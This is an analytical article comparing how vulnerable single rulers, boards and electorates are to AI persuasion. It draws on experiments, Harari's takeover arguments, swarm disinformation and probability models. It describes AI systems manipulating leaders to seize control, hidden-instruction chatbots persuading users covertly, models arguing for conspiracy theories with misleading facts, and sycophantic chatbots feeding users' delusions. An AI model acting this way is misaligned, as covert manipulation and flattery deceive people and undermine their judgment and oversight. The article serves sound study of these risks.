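# Are Centralized or Distributed Human Decision Structures More Vulnerable to Persuasive AI?

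## What is being compared, and who says which side is weaker?

A decision structure sets who decides a matter, by what rule, and on whose information. It is centralized when one person or a very small group can decide alone, such as an absolute ruler or a founder who controls a company's votes. It is distributed when several people or bodies must agree or can check one another, as in a legislature, a referendum, or a government with independent courts. Writers have argued since antiquity about which kind is easier to persuade into a mistake. The question has returned because AI systems can argue with very large numbers of people at once and can also advise a single leader daily.

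No experiment appears to have compared how well the same AI persuades a lone leader, a board and an electorate. An answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as experiments on individuals, formal models of voting groups, the history of propaganda and espionage, and research on how groups make and correct errors.

Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do through communication, honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. The persuader is whoever tries to bring about a particular decision, and may be a person using AI or an AI system pursuing its own goal.

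Suppose a city must approve or reject a ten-year contract for a private company to run its parking and traffic systems, and the city would pay more than it does now for worse service. Depending on the city's charter, the decision belongs to the mayor alone, a five-member board that votes by majority, or the voters in a referendum. If the company seeks approval by sending out accurate figures on its record elsewhere, it is persuading, whereas if it invents five hundred residents who write in to praise the plan, it is manipulating.

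### Three things that "centralized" can mean

The best-known modern argument comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, in his book *Nexus* (2024) and the interviews around it. Harari told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that a dictatorship is a centralized information network, in which all the information flows to one hub and one person makes the decisions. A democracy spreads both the information and the decisions. It also keeps what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections, courts and a free press, which can find and undo mistakes at the centre.

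That definition combines three separate questions: who holds the decision, where the information comes from, and whether anyone can reverse the result. In the Soviet Union, all three were centralized. Elsewhere they are often separate. An electorate of millions may get nearly all its news from one broadcaster, so the decision is distributed but the information is not. A president may decide alone but hear from rival intelligence agencies eager to expose each other's errors. Businesses that use AI are a current example of many deciders relying on few sources. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through programming interfaces. Thousands of firms make their own choices, but a fault in one of these suppliers could still mislead many of them at once.

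How easily a decision can be reversed also varies. The mayor might sign the parking contract alone while the council keeps a right to cancel it within sixty days. A referendum might bind the city for the full ten years. Formal rules can also mislead about who can reverse a decision. In his conversation with Gardels, Harari gives the examples of Russia and Venezuela, where elections continue but the government controls the courts and the media that would make them a real check.

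The labels "centralized" and "distributed" therefore fit individual decisions better than whole countries. The United States distributes the power to pass a law among two chambers, a president and the courts, yet its president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval.

### Vulnerability, damage and recovery

Vulnerability here means the chance that a given persuasive effort changes the decision. If the board would approve the contract with probability 0.3 without a campaign, and 0.5 after the company spends a certain sum on AI-written arguments, its vulnerability to that effort is 0.2, assuming the campaign doesn't put off anyone who would have voted yes.

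A structure that is harder to persuade can still have the larger expected loss, because that loss also depends on how much damage a wrong decision does and how long the structure takes to recover from it. In an example with invented figures, the contract loses the city $1 million a month. A campaign has a 40% chance of persuading the mayor, but the council notices and cancels the contract after two months, so the expected loss is 0.4 × $2 million, or $0.8 million. The same campaign has only a 10% chance of swaying a referendum, but nobody can cancel the result for 120 months, so the expected loss is 0.1 × $120 million, or $12 million, which is fifteen times as much.

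*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes possible routes to catastrophe, makes a similar distinction where the stakes are much higher. It argues that concentrated power alone is not enough to establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must also explain how influence leads to harm and why the available means of correction fail. It does not treat either concentrated or widely spread power as automatically safe.

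"A given effort" can mean equal total cost or equal effort per person, and the two comparisons may give different answers. An hour of conversation is a lot for one mayor, but divided among 60,000 voters it gives each of them less than a tenth of a second. For most of history this made it expensive to persuade voters one by one, so campaigns broadcast a single message to everybody. If AI makes each extra conversation nearly free, a fixed budget buys far more persuasion of the public than it used to, but only a little more of a mayor, whom lobbyists could already afford to meet in person. Much of the disagreement below comes from writers who consider only equal cost or only equal effort per person.

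### Where the pressure comes from

In the most familiar case, a person uses AI as a tool. For example, the company's lobbyist has a model write a different letter to every voter, or prepare an hour-by-hour plan for winning over the mayor. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, concludes that the most plausible near-term threat is this kind of hybrid, with AI supplying scale and adaptation and people supplying cultural knowledge, credibility and strategic judgment. The persuader can also be an insider. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a governing elite that can pay to shift public opinion before a policy is chosen. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite can shape public preferences instead of being limited by them. In the model, this pulls society toward an even split, because a closely divided public is the cheapest to move to a majority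 for the other side if the elite later wants the opposite policy.

An AI system might also pursue a goal of its own, a possibility Harari stresses. A knife cannot decide whether to murder someone or cut salad, he told Jiménez Barca in *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), whereas an AI system is an agent that makes decisions. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) describes AI systems that are already beginning to influence how states decide whether and when to fight. A system that had its own aim and regularly took part in briefings would not have to break in from outside, and it would have more access than a lobbyist usually gets.

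The remaining source of pressure, which involves no aim, is sycophancy, the tendency of an adviser or AI system to tell people what they want to hear. CyberPeace, reporting on 2026 research by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, describes "delusional spiraling", in which a person shares a half-formed belief with a chatbot, the chatbot agrees, the person returns more confident, and the cycle repeats. Its example is a man named Torres, with no history of mental illness, who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in an artificial reality. This extreme case is little evidence of how often milder ones occur. But a mayor who already likes the parking contract, and asks an agreeable chatbot whether it is sound, could go through the same cycle on a smaller scale. In a 2022 article quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, the political scientists Farrell,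 Newman and Wallace applied the idea to states, arguing that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies".

A persuasion campaign pushes everyone toward one outcome, but a flattering AI system pushes each user toward whatever that user already favours, so the decision structure affects the two differently. On a divided board of five, flattery would probably make members on both sides more committed to their views, and the vote might come out much as before. The mayor, deciding alone, has no opposing members to offset the effect, and a board that leans one way from the start would be no better off. Keeping hostile outsiders away would not help either, because the pressure comes from a tool the decision-makers chose themselves.

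### Harari's case against the single ruler

Harari told Gardels that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. When one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire. Autocrats also tend to be paranoid, and courtiers have long exploited their suspicions. Harari says learning to manipulate such a ruler would be "like stealing candy from a baby" for an AI system, which would be a more capable subordinate than any general or eunuch.

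In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that an AI system needs to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual" to take over an authoritarian network. He grants that it might also learn to manipulate a US president, but the United States has several centres of power, so the system could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and NGOs.

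The structural half of this is strong. If a persuader needs one agreement in one system and several in another, the second is harder to capture, provided that the several parties do not all fall for the same thing. The psychological half is shakier. In another interview, Harari says that the only missing ingredient for an algorithmic takeover of an authoritarian regime is that the people at the top develop enough trust in the algorithm. A paranoid ruler seems an odd candidate for that. Suspicion may give a trusted adviser something to exploit, but it also makes trusted advisers rare. The historical record he draws on has a gap as well: chronicles remember the emperors whom courtiers controlled, and they are less likely to record the courtiers who tried and got nowhere. (Autocrats do have a further weakness in the quality of what reaches them. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a formal model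 of dictatorship, rulers come to prize loyalty over competence and end up in an information bubble.)

He is also writing about the seizure of a whole state, which takes many decisions over a long time. Several of the checks he lists act only after the president has acted. A court can strike down an order and the press can expose a deception, but neither has to agree beforehand. These checks speed up recovery from a bad order but do less to lower the chance that a single persuasive effort produces one.

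Harari thinks democracies are vulnerable too. He told Spotmedia that democracy collapses if bots and algorithms make up most of the voices in a political conversation, and he wants governments to ban AI systems that pose as people. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of *Nexus*, describes the book's further concern that voters lose the ability to understand and challenge what their leaders do as computers take over more decisions. Democracies then lose the ability to correct their mistakes, on which the case for democracy rests.

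### The case against the crowd

The opposing thesis is that publics are open, numerous and now easy to reach, while a small body can be defended. Herodotus tells an early version, in which Aristagoras of Miletus went looking for allies against Persia in about 499 BC. The Spartan king Cleomenes sent him away for proposing to take the Spartans a three months' journey from the sea (Livius, *Herodotus, bk 5, logos 14*), but the Athenian assembly voted him twenty ships. Herodotus concludes that it is "easier to deceive many than one" (Perseids translation). This is one story about two cities with different interests, so it proves little, but the intuition has lasted. Thomas Hobbes, who preferred monarchy, called democracy "nothing more than an aristocracy of orators" (quoted in Jakonen, *Needed but Unwanted*, 2016). He was more even-handed in *Leviathan* (1651, Standard Ebooks text), where he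 allows that orators seduce assemblies just as flatterers seduce monarchs.

The modern version replaces the orator with software. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward a shared goal while varying their tone, and adapt to the responses they get. One adversary could run thousands of such personas. For a vote, the most important mechanism is false consensus. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence, so many accounts that seem unrelated can sway them even with poor arguments. A large group can also outperform experts only while its members judge independently, meaning that one member's error makes another's no more likely. A swarm that feeds everyone the same error removes that advantage. Schroeder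 and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content, and do not present them as established.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the security researcher Bruce Schneier reached a related conclusion before today's AI systems existed. Their *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018) argues that democracies depend on citizens sharing a rough understanding of who the political actors are and how they can form coalitions. An attacker who floods public debate can break that understanding. Autocracies lack this weakness because their rulers gain when nobody knows whom to rally behind. In *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), Farrell and Schneier use this difference to explain why the same disinformation campaigns stabilize the regime in Russia but destabilize the United States. Their argument concerns damage to a system over time, however. A flooded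 debate may leave citizens confused and distrustful without changing how they vote on any one question.

The other half of the thesis, that a city can protect a small body, rests more on ordinary security practice than on AI research. The city can vet five board members, train them to recognize manipulation, log their contacts with the company and pay for an independent review of the contract, but it cannot do all this for 60,000 voters. However, having so few targets also lets the persuader study each member's history, friends and grievances. Swarms can also reach officials directly. Schroeder and colleagues list, among other harms, synthetic harassment that is tailored to its victim and drives politicians and journalists out of public life.

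In the parking contract example, the mayor is the weak point by Harari's reasoning, because the company has only one person to persuade. By the opposing thesis, the weak point is the referendum, because the company can reach every voter at little cost and nobody can guard them all. Neither argument gives a reason to think the board is the weakest of the three. The company must persuade three members instead of one person, and the city can still protect all five members. But the board has this advantage only if its members form their views separately. If three of them rely on the same consultant's summary of the contract, the company needs to mislead only the consultant.

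## How far can AI systems move people's views and actions?

Most research on AI persuasion uses the same kind of survey experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100, exchange text messages with an AI system instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect, reported in percentage points, is the difference in average agreement between the two groups. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50, so it does not measure the share of people the AI system won over.

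AI systems have quickly become more persuasive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled the results of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI systems about as persuasive as people on average. The results varied widely with the model and with whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average is now out of date, because newer models in live conversation are more persuasive than people, including professional persuaders.

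### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers filed their plans before collecting data. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, with conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The control group also chatted with an AI system, ChatGPT-4o, but about a non-political topic, so the measured effect comes from the persuasion and not just from chatting with a machine.

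The debaters and canvassers all did worse than the AI systems, even though the researchers gave the human side considerable help. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

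| Human persuaders | Their effect against the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

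A debater's average reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, whereas the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, but it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

In the most quoted result from these experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. These shares overstate how many people were converted. They are not adjusted for the control group, so they include people who would have crossed the midpoint of the scale anyway, because answers can vary from one time to the next. They also count a small step across the midpoint the same as a complete reversal. The gap between AI and human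 persuaders, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 16.5 points, is more reliable because the same variation inflates both shares.

Most of the change also wears off. When the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### What makes a model persuasive

In an earlier and larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

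Using ten times more computing power in training was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 points, less than many people had feared. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also built a second model to choose, from at least a dozen draft replies, the one it predicted would shift the listener most. This raised an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions. Smaller developers can therefore supply strongly persuasive AI too.

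Tailoring the message to the listener added only 0.4 points on average. Argyle and co-authors (2025), who tested older models, also found that tailored messages had little advantage over one generic message. Unlike Hackenburg's team, they found little gain from interaction either. The small gains from tailoring weaken the argument that small decision-making bodies are vulnerable because a persuader can study each member closely. They don't refute it, because the personal information in the larger study was limited to a short statement of opinion and some facts such as age and party, much less than a lobbyist knows after watching a mayor for ten years.

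The most persuasive single instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. It also made the models less accurate, apparently because a model pushed to make many claims runs out of true ones. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under this one. But the false claims don't seem to have increased persuasion. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

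The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods had an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in conversations using that combination were inaccurate.

The later experiments with debaters fit this account. Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims almost perfectly predicted how persuasive each group was, whether human or machine. But the slowdown also changed other things. Long, instant replies may leave readers less time to think of objections, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues mention.

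Some evidence also goes against the account. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Instructing the models to use facts made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but it nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the share of people who took the side argued, from 20 percentage points to 11. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Urging the listener to do something concrete, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. The study did not assign these tactics at random, so a model may have urged action on people who were already changing their minds.

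Chen and colleagues also compared AI systems with real campaign advertisements. On the tuition issue, AI conversations raised support by 20 points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video ran for a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns, so part of the difference may be due to people spending longer in the conversations. Claude models ranked as the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 generally as the least, with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 between them, although the margins of error overlap.

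### Arguing for what is false

Experiments only partly support the idea that AI systems persuade mainly when they are right. This is a concern because a persuader who wants a bad decision will often have a weak case.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. An AI system then argued for or against it. The researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards from one version of GPT-4o. Belief rose by 13.6 points when this version argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against them, although fact-checks classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

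Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. When the model argued against a conspiracy theory, 16% of people shifted their views by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People were also more careful in public than in private. In a mock social media task, talking someone out of a theory greatly changed what they were willing to post, whereas talking someone into one had little effect.

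The effect also depended on how the model behaved. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. Its remaining power to promote them came largely from true facts arranged to mislead. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction to promote conspiracies and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. Persuaders can choose their model, so one firm's safeguards protect people only from persuaders who have to use that firm's product.

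Participants who then read a point-by-point correction believed the theory less than they had at the start. But they received the correction immediately, from a source that could identify exactly which false claims they had heard. A city council that approved a contract based on false figures would first have to discover that the figures were false.

People's beliefs about an AI system also affect how far it moves their views. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, and frequent users moved less. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which all participants discussed a matter of opinion with an AI system, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to a machine argued back less, because they saw no point in trying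 to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Harari's proposed ban on AI systems that pose as people might prevent fake crowds, but on this evidence it would not make an AI system that discloses what it is less persuasive. However, the topics in these studies were trivial, and people may argue back more on issues that matter to them, such as their taxes.

Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found in 2026 that AI systems persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that general warnings before the conversation can also reduce AI's persuasive effect.

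### From opinions to actions

A decision is an act, such as a vote or a signature, and people who change their opinion do not always act on it. For this reason, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and clicked to sign. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

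The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Instructing the AI to supply facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The two effects showed no detectable correlation across models and strategies, though the experiments had only 15 and eight conditions and could have missed a modest one. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

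In the parking contract case, a company that wants to win a referendum could gain by getting its existing supporters to vote, without changing anyone's mind. A mayor who already leans towards the contract may need only some encouragement to sign it.

AI systems can also persuade people to donate money. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with professionals, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked with canvassers who knew the cause gave about 7 pence more. Some months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, and none of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade people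 to risk losing a job or an election.

### Eight weeks in ordinary use

All of these participants had agreed to take part in a conversation, usually for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

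One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The remaining participants also used an unmodified chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If support for a $1,500 monthly payment were counted as votes in a referendum, stealth persuasion would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be zero, or more than 3 points, which would decide a close vote.

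The effect was small partly because many participants never saw the message. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up easily in conversations about work and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

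Low reach can't be the whole explanation, because the effect on people the message did reach was only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark is also weaker than a sustained argument, and a typical stealth conversation included only about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a stealth remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect on those reached was about 0.14, although that group was not random.

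Hidden instructions can shift attitudes when the subject does come up. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later.

Even with the restrained version, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers, and outsiders could detect the push by asking its chatbot the same questions over time.

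Velez and colleagues note that their study could overstate AI's influence, because few Americans have firm views on its subject and the payments led to more conversations than people would have in ordinary life. It could also understate that influence, because they used only a hidden instruction, without the special training that makes models more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study.

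### Is attention the bottleneck?

Tadepalli argues that AI systems can win a debate but cannot make people listen, and that this explains the gap between laboratory and field results. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now get technology that beats expert persuaders in experiments, so Tadepalli expects to see cases of it working outside experiments, but finds none.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, similarly argues that today's systems probably do not out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a whole group takes for granted. Short chats with participants who are paid to stay test very little of that. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also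 thinks that turning the ability into influence will be harder than the experiments suggest.

The available figures suggest that few people choose to discuss politics with AI systems. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom to vote for. The people who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are the hardest to change.

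Tadepalli's argument from silence is weaker evidence than these figures, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect and a shift of one or two points would be hard to separate from the other causes of an election result. The attention limit may also loosen. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves open whether people will choose to have long political conversations with AI systems, and Velez and colleagues expect more opportunities for persuasion as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives.

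A deeper objection is that a persuader does not always need the target's attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which AI systems reach a person directly and also through close allies, constituents and a social media feed, so the person might be unable to avoid them. Lobbyists have long influenced officials this way, through their friends and voters. But the scenario assumes that the allies and constituents will listen, so the AI systems would still need those people's attention.

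Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, suggests that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and also serves the persuader, and then show them true evidence. A very capable AI system could be extraordinarily good at finding such overlaps, which would give people reason to listen to it. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, accepts that current systems are within the human range of persuasiveness but expects that they could soon exceed the best human persuaders.

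No experiment has tested these arguments about what future systems might do. For now, the measurements favour the view that attention is the main limit on persuading the general public. But that limit depends on people having little reason to engage, and people whose job is to make the decision have to engage.

### A busy official and an indifferent voter

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a member of the public, alone, in a short text conversation about a question they had no power to settle. The results are weak evidence about how a board whose members argue with each other would respond, and they don't settle whether officials respond to the same arguments as the public. They do help to estimate how much attention persuaders can get and how much influence that attention gives them.

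Suppose that 1% of the 60,000 voters in the city with the parking contract are willing to discuss the contract with the company's AI system, roughly the rate that Huxiu reports. If each conversation had the same effect as the open conversation in the field experiment, 600 conversations would yield about 126 votes, or 0.2% of the total. If every voter took part, the same effect would yield 12,600 votes. The company would therefore gain much more from finding voters who will talk to its AI system than from making the system twice as persuasive.

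The mayor cannot ignore the contract in the same way, because somebody will have to read it, attend meetings about it and answer questions in public. If the mayor asks a chatbot to explain the terms, the mayor has already raised the subject, which gives the chatbot an opening that the stealth chatbot seldom got with ordinary users.

However, officials also have limited attention. An aide may reduce everything to one page, and the mayor may spend ten minutes on it. An AI system would then probably lose the advantage it gets from volume, as it did against the debaters when the researchers slowed it down, and would add little to what a good lobbyist can already do. A mayor who consults a chatbot for hours every week, by contrast, gives the AI system enough time and attention to use that advantage.

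Because persuasion fades, it also matters how quickly each structure decides. A mayor who can sign the same afternoon acts while the effect is strongest. A board may not meet for two weeks, and a referendum may be months away. By then, most of the effect of a single conversation would have faded, and the company would have to persuade people again.

Binder's argument may also imply that a lone decider is more vulnerable to persuasion. A contract that costs the city money could still help the mayor, for instance by producing good headlines before an election. An AI system that looked for cases like this could persuade the mayor using only true statements. It would have more trouble persuading the electorate this way, because voters as a group pay for the contract.

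## Does requiring more people to agree make a decision harder to sway?

Suppose the company with the parking contract can win over any one person with probability q, everyone starts out opposed, and each person decides independently. A mayor who decides alone then approves the contract with probability q. Whether a board is harder to sway depends on q, by an argument that dates to 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem in reverse

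In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about how often a majority picks the right one of two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version in which voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, and with more tosses it becomes less likely that most of them come up wrong. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single voter does better than any larger group.

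To apply this to persuasion, count being won over as the error. If a body has n members and needs k approvals, the persuader gets them with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For a board of five that needs three approvals, with q = 0.30, this gives 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or about 0.16.

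| Chance of winning over one person (q) | Mayor alone | Majority of five | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 68% | 75% |

A board is much harder to sway than a mayor when the persuader is weak, but easier to sway once the chance of persuading each person, q, exceeds one half. AI may be bringing persuaders close to that threshold. After Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system argue for a proposal, 48% of its initial opponents supported it, though this figure overstates real conversions. At q = 0.48, the board approves the contract 46% of the time, only slightly less often than the mayor.

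A board's general record is a poor guide to its q on a particular contract. People can be right about most of the questions they face and still be usually wrong about one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which the witnesses seem honest but lie. A dishonest persuader tries to create that kind of case.

### When opinion is already divided

So far everyone has started out opposed. Suppose instead that each person would approve the contract with probability 0.4 without a campaign and 0.6 with one. The campaign raises the mayor's chance of approving by 20 percentage points. It raises the chance that a majority of a five-member board approves from 32% to 68%, and the chance for an eleven-member board from 25% to 75%. The boards are now more vulnerable than the mayor. Majority voting increases a campaign's effect when the campaign changes which side most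 members are likely to take, and reduces it when most members stay on the same side.

The company is more likely to win the board's vote if some members already support the contract. At q = 0.30, its chance is 16% when all five members are opposed. If one member already supports the contract, the company needs two of the remaining four, and its chance rises to 35%, which is higher than its 30% chance with an opposed mayor. If two members already support it, the company needs only one more, and its chance is 66%.

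In a referendum where 49.5% of the 60,000 voters would vote yes anyway, the company needs to convert only about 300 people. But if only 1% of voters would talk to its AI system, it could expect to gain 126 votes, less than half of what it needs.

### A persuader who keeps trying

An AI system can easily argue with the same person many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the person resists all m attempts with probability (1 − q)^m. At q = 0.30, three attempts persuade the mayor with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. Each board member is persuaded with the same probability, so three attempts per member now persuade a majority of a five-member board 78% of the time and a majority of an eleven-member board 86% of the time.

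The board loses its advantage on the second attempt, when each member's chance of having given in reaches 51%. A weaker persuader needs seven attempts at q = 0.10 and 69 at q = 0.01. Having more members protects a decision only while each member is more likely than not to resist the whole campaign, which is much harder than resisting one conversation.

These figures assume the persuader gets the same number of attempts with each person. If the total number of attempts is the same instead, the mayor is always the easier target. Five conversations with the mayor succeed 83% of the time, whereas one with each of the five board members succeeds 16% of the time. With fifteen conversations, or three per board member, the figures rise to 99.5% and 78%, so the board loses most of its advantage when conversations are plentiful.

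The result also depends on whether persuaded members stay persuaded until the vote. Suppose the contract comes up for a vote three times, the company tries to persuade each person once before each vote, and everyone returns to their original view in between. The board then has a 41% chance of approving the contract at least once, compared with 66% for the mayor. The board is harder to sway in this case because the company has to persuade three members in the same round. If persuasion lasts, the company can win them over one at a time. The effects in the experiments faded over months, so a campaign run in the last few days before a vote is closer to the case where persuasion lasts.

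Real attempts are not fully independent, because some people are harder to fool than others and they make up a growing share of those who have not yet been fooled. The best available measurement comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analysed eight months of simulated phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link) sent to 19,789 employees of a large healthcare organization. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. The average click rate across all the messages was about 13%. If the attempts had been fully independent, that rate would have led roughly 65% of employees to click at least once. The simple formula therefore slightly overstates the effect of persistence here.

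Clicking a link takes a moment's inattention, unlike approving a ten-year contract, so the study provides little evidence about the right value of q for a board. But it does show that q can depend heavily on the message. An email about an Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about vacation policy got 30.8%. A persuader who can try many approaches can use one that works better than average.

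### One approval or several

A phishing attacker may need only one employee to click. If each employee has a 9.7% chance of clicking, the attacker gets in 40% of the time with five employees and 95% of the time with thirty. Adding people makes this kind of structure weaker, even if each of them is careful.

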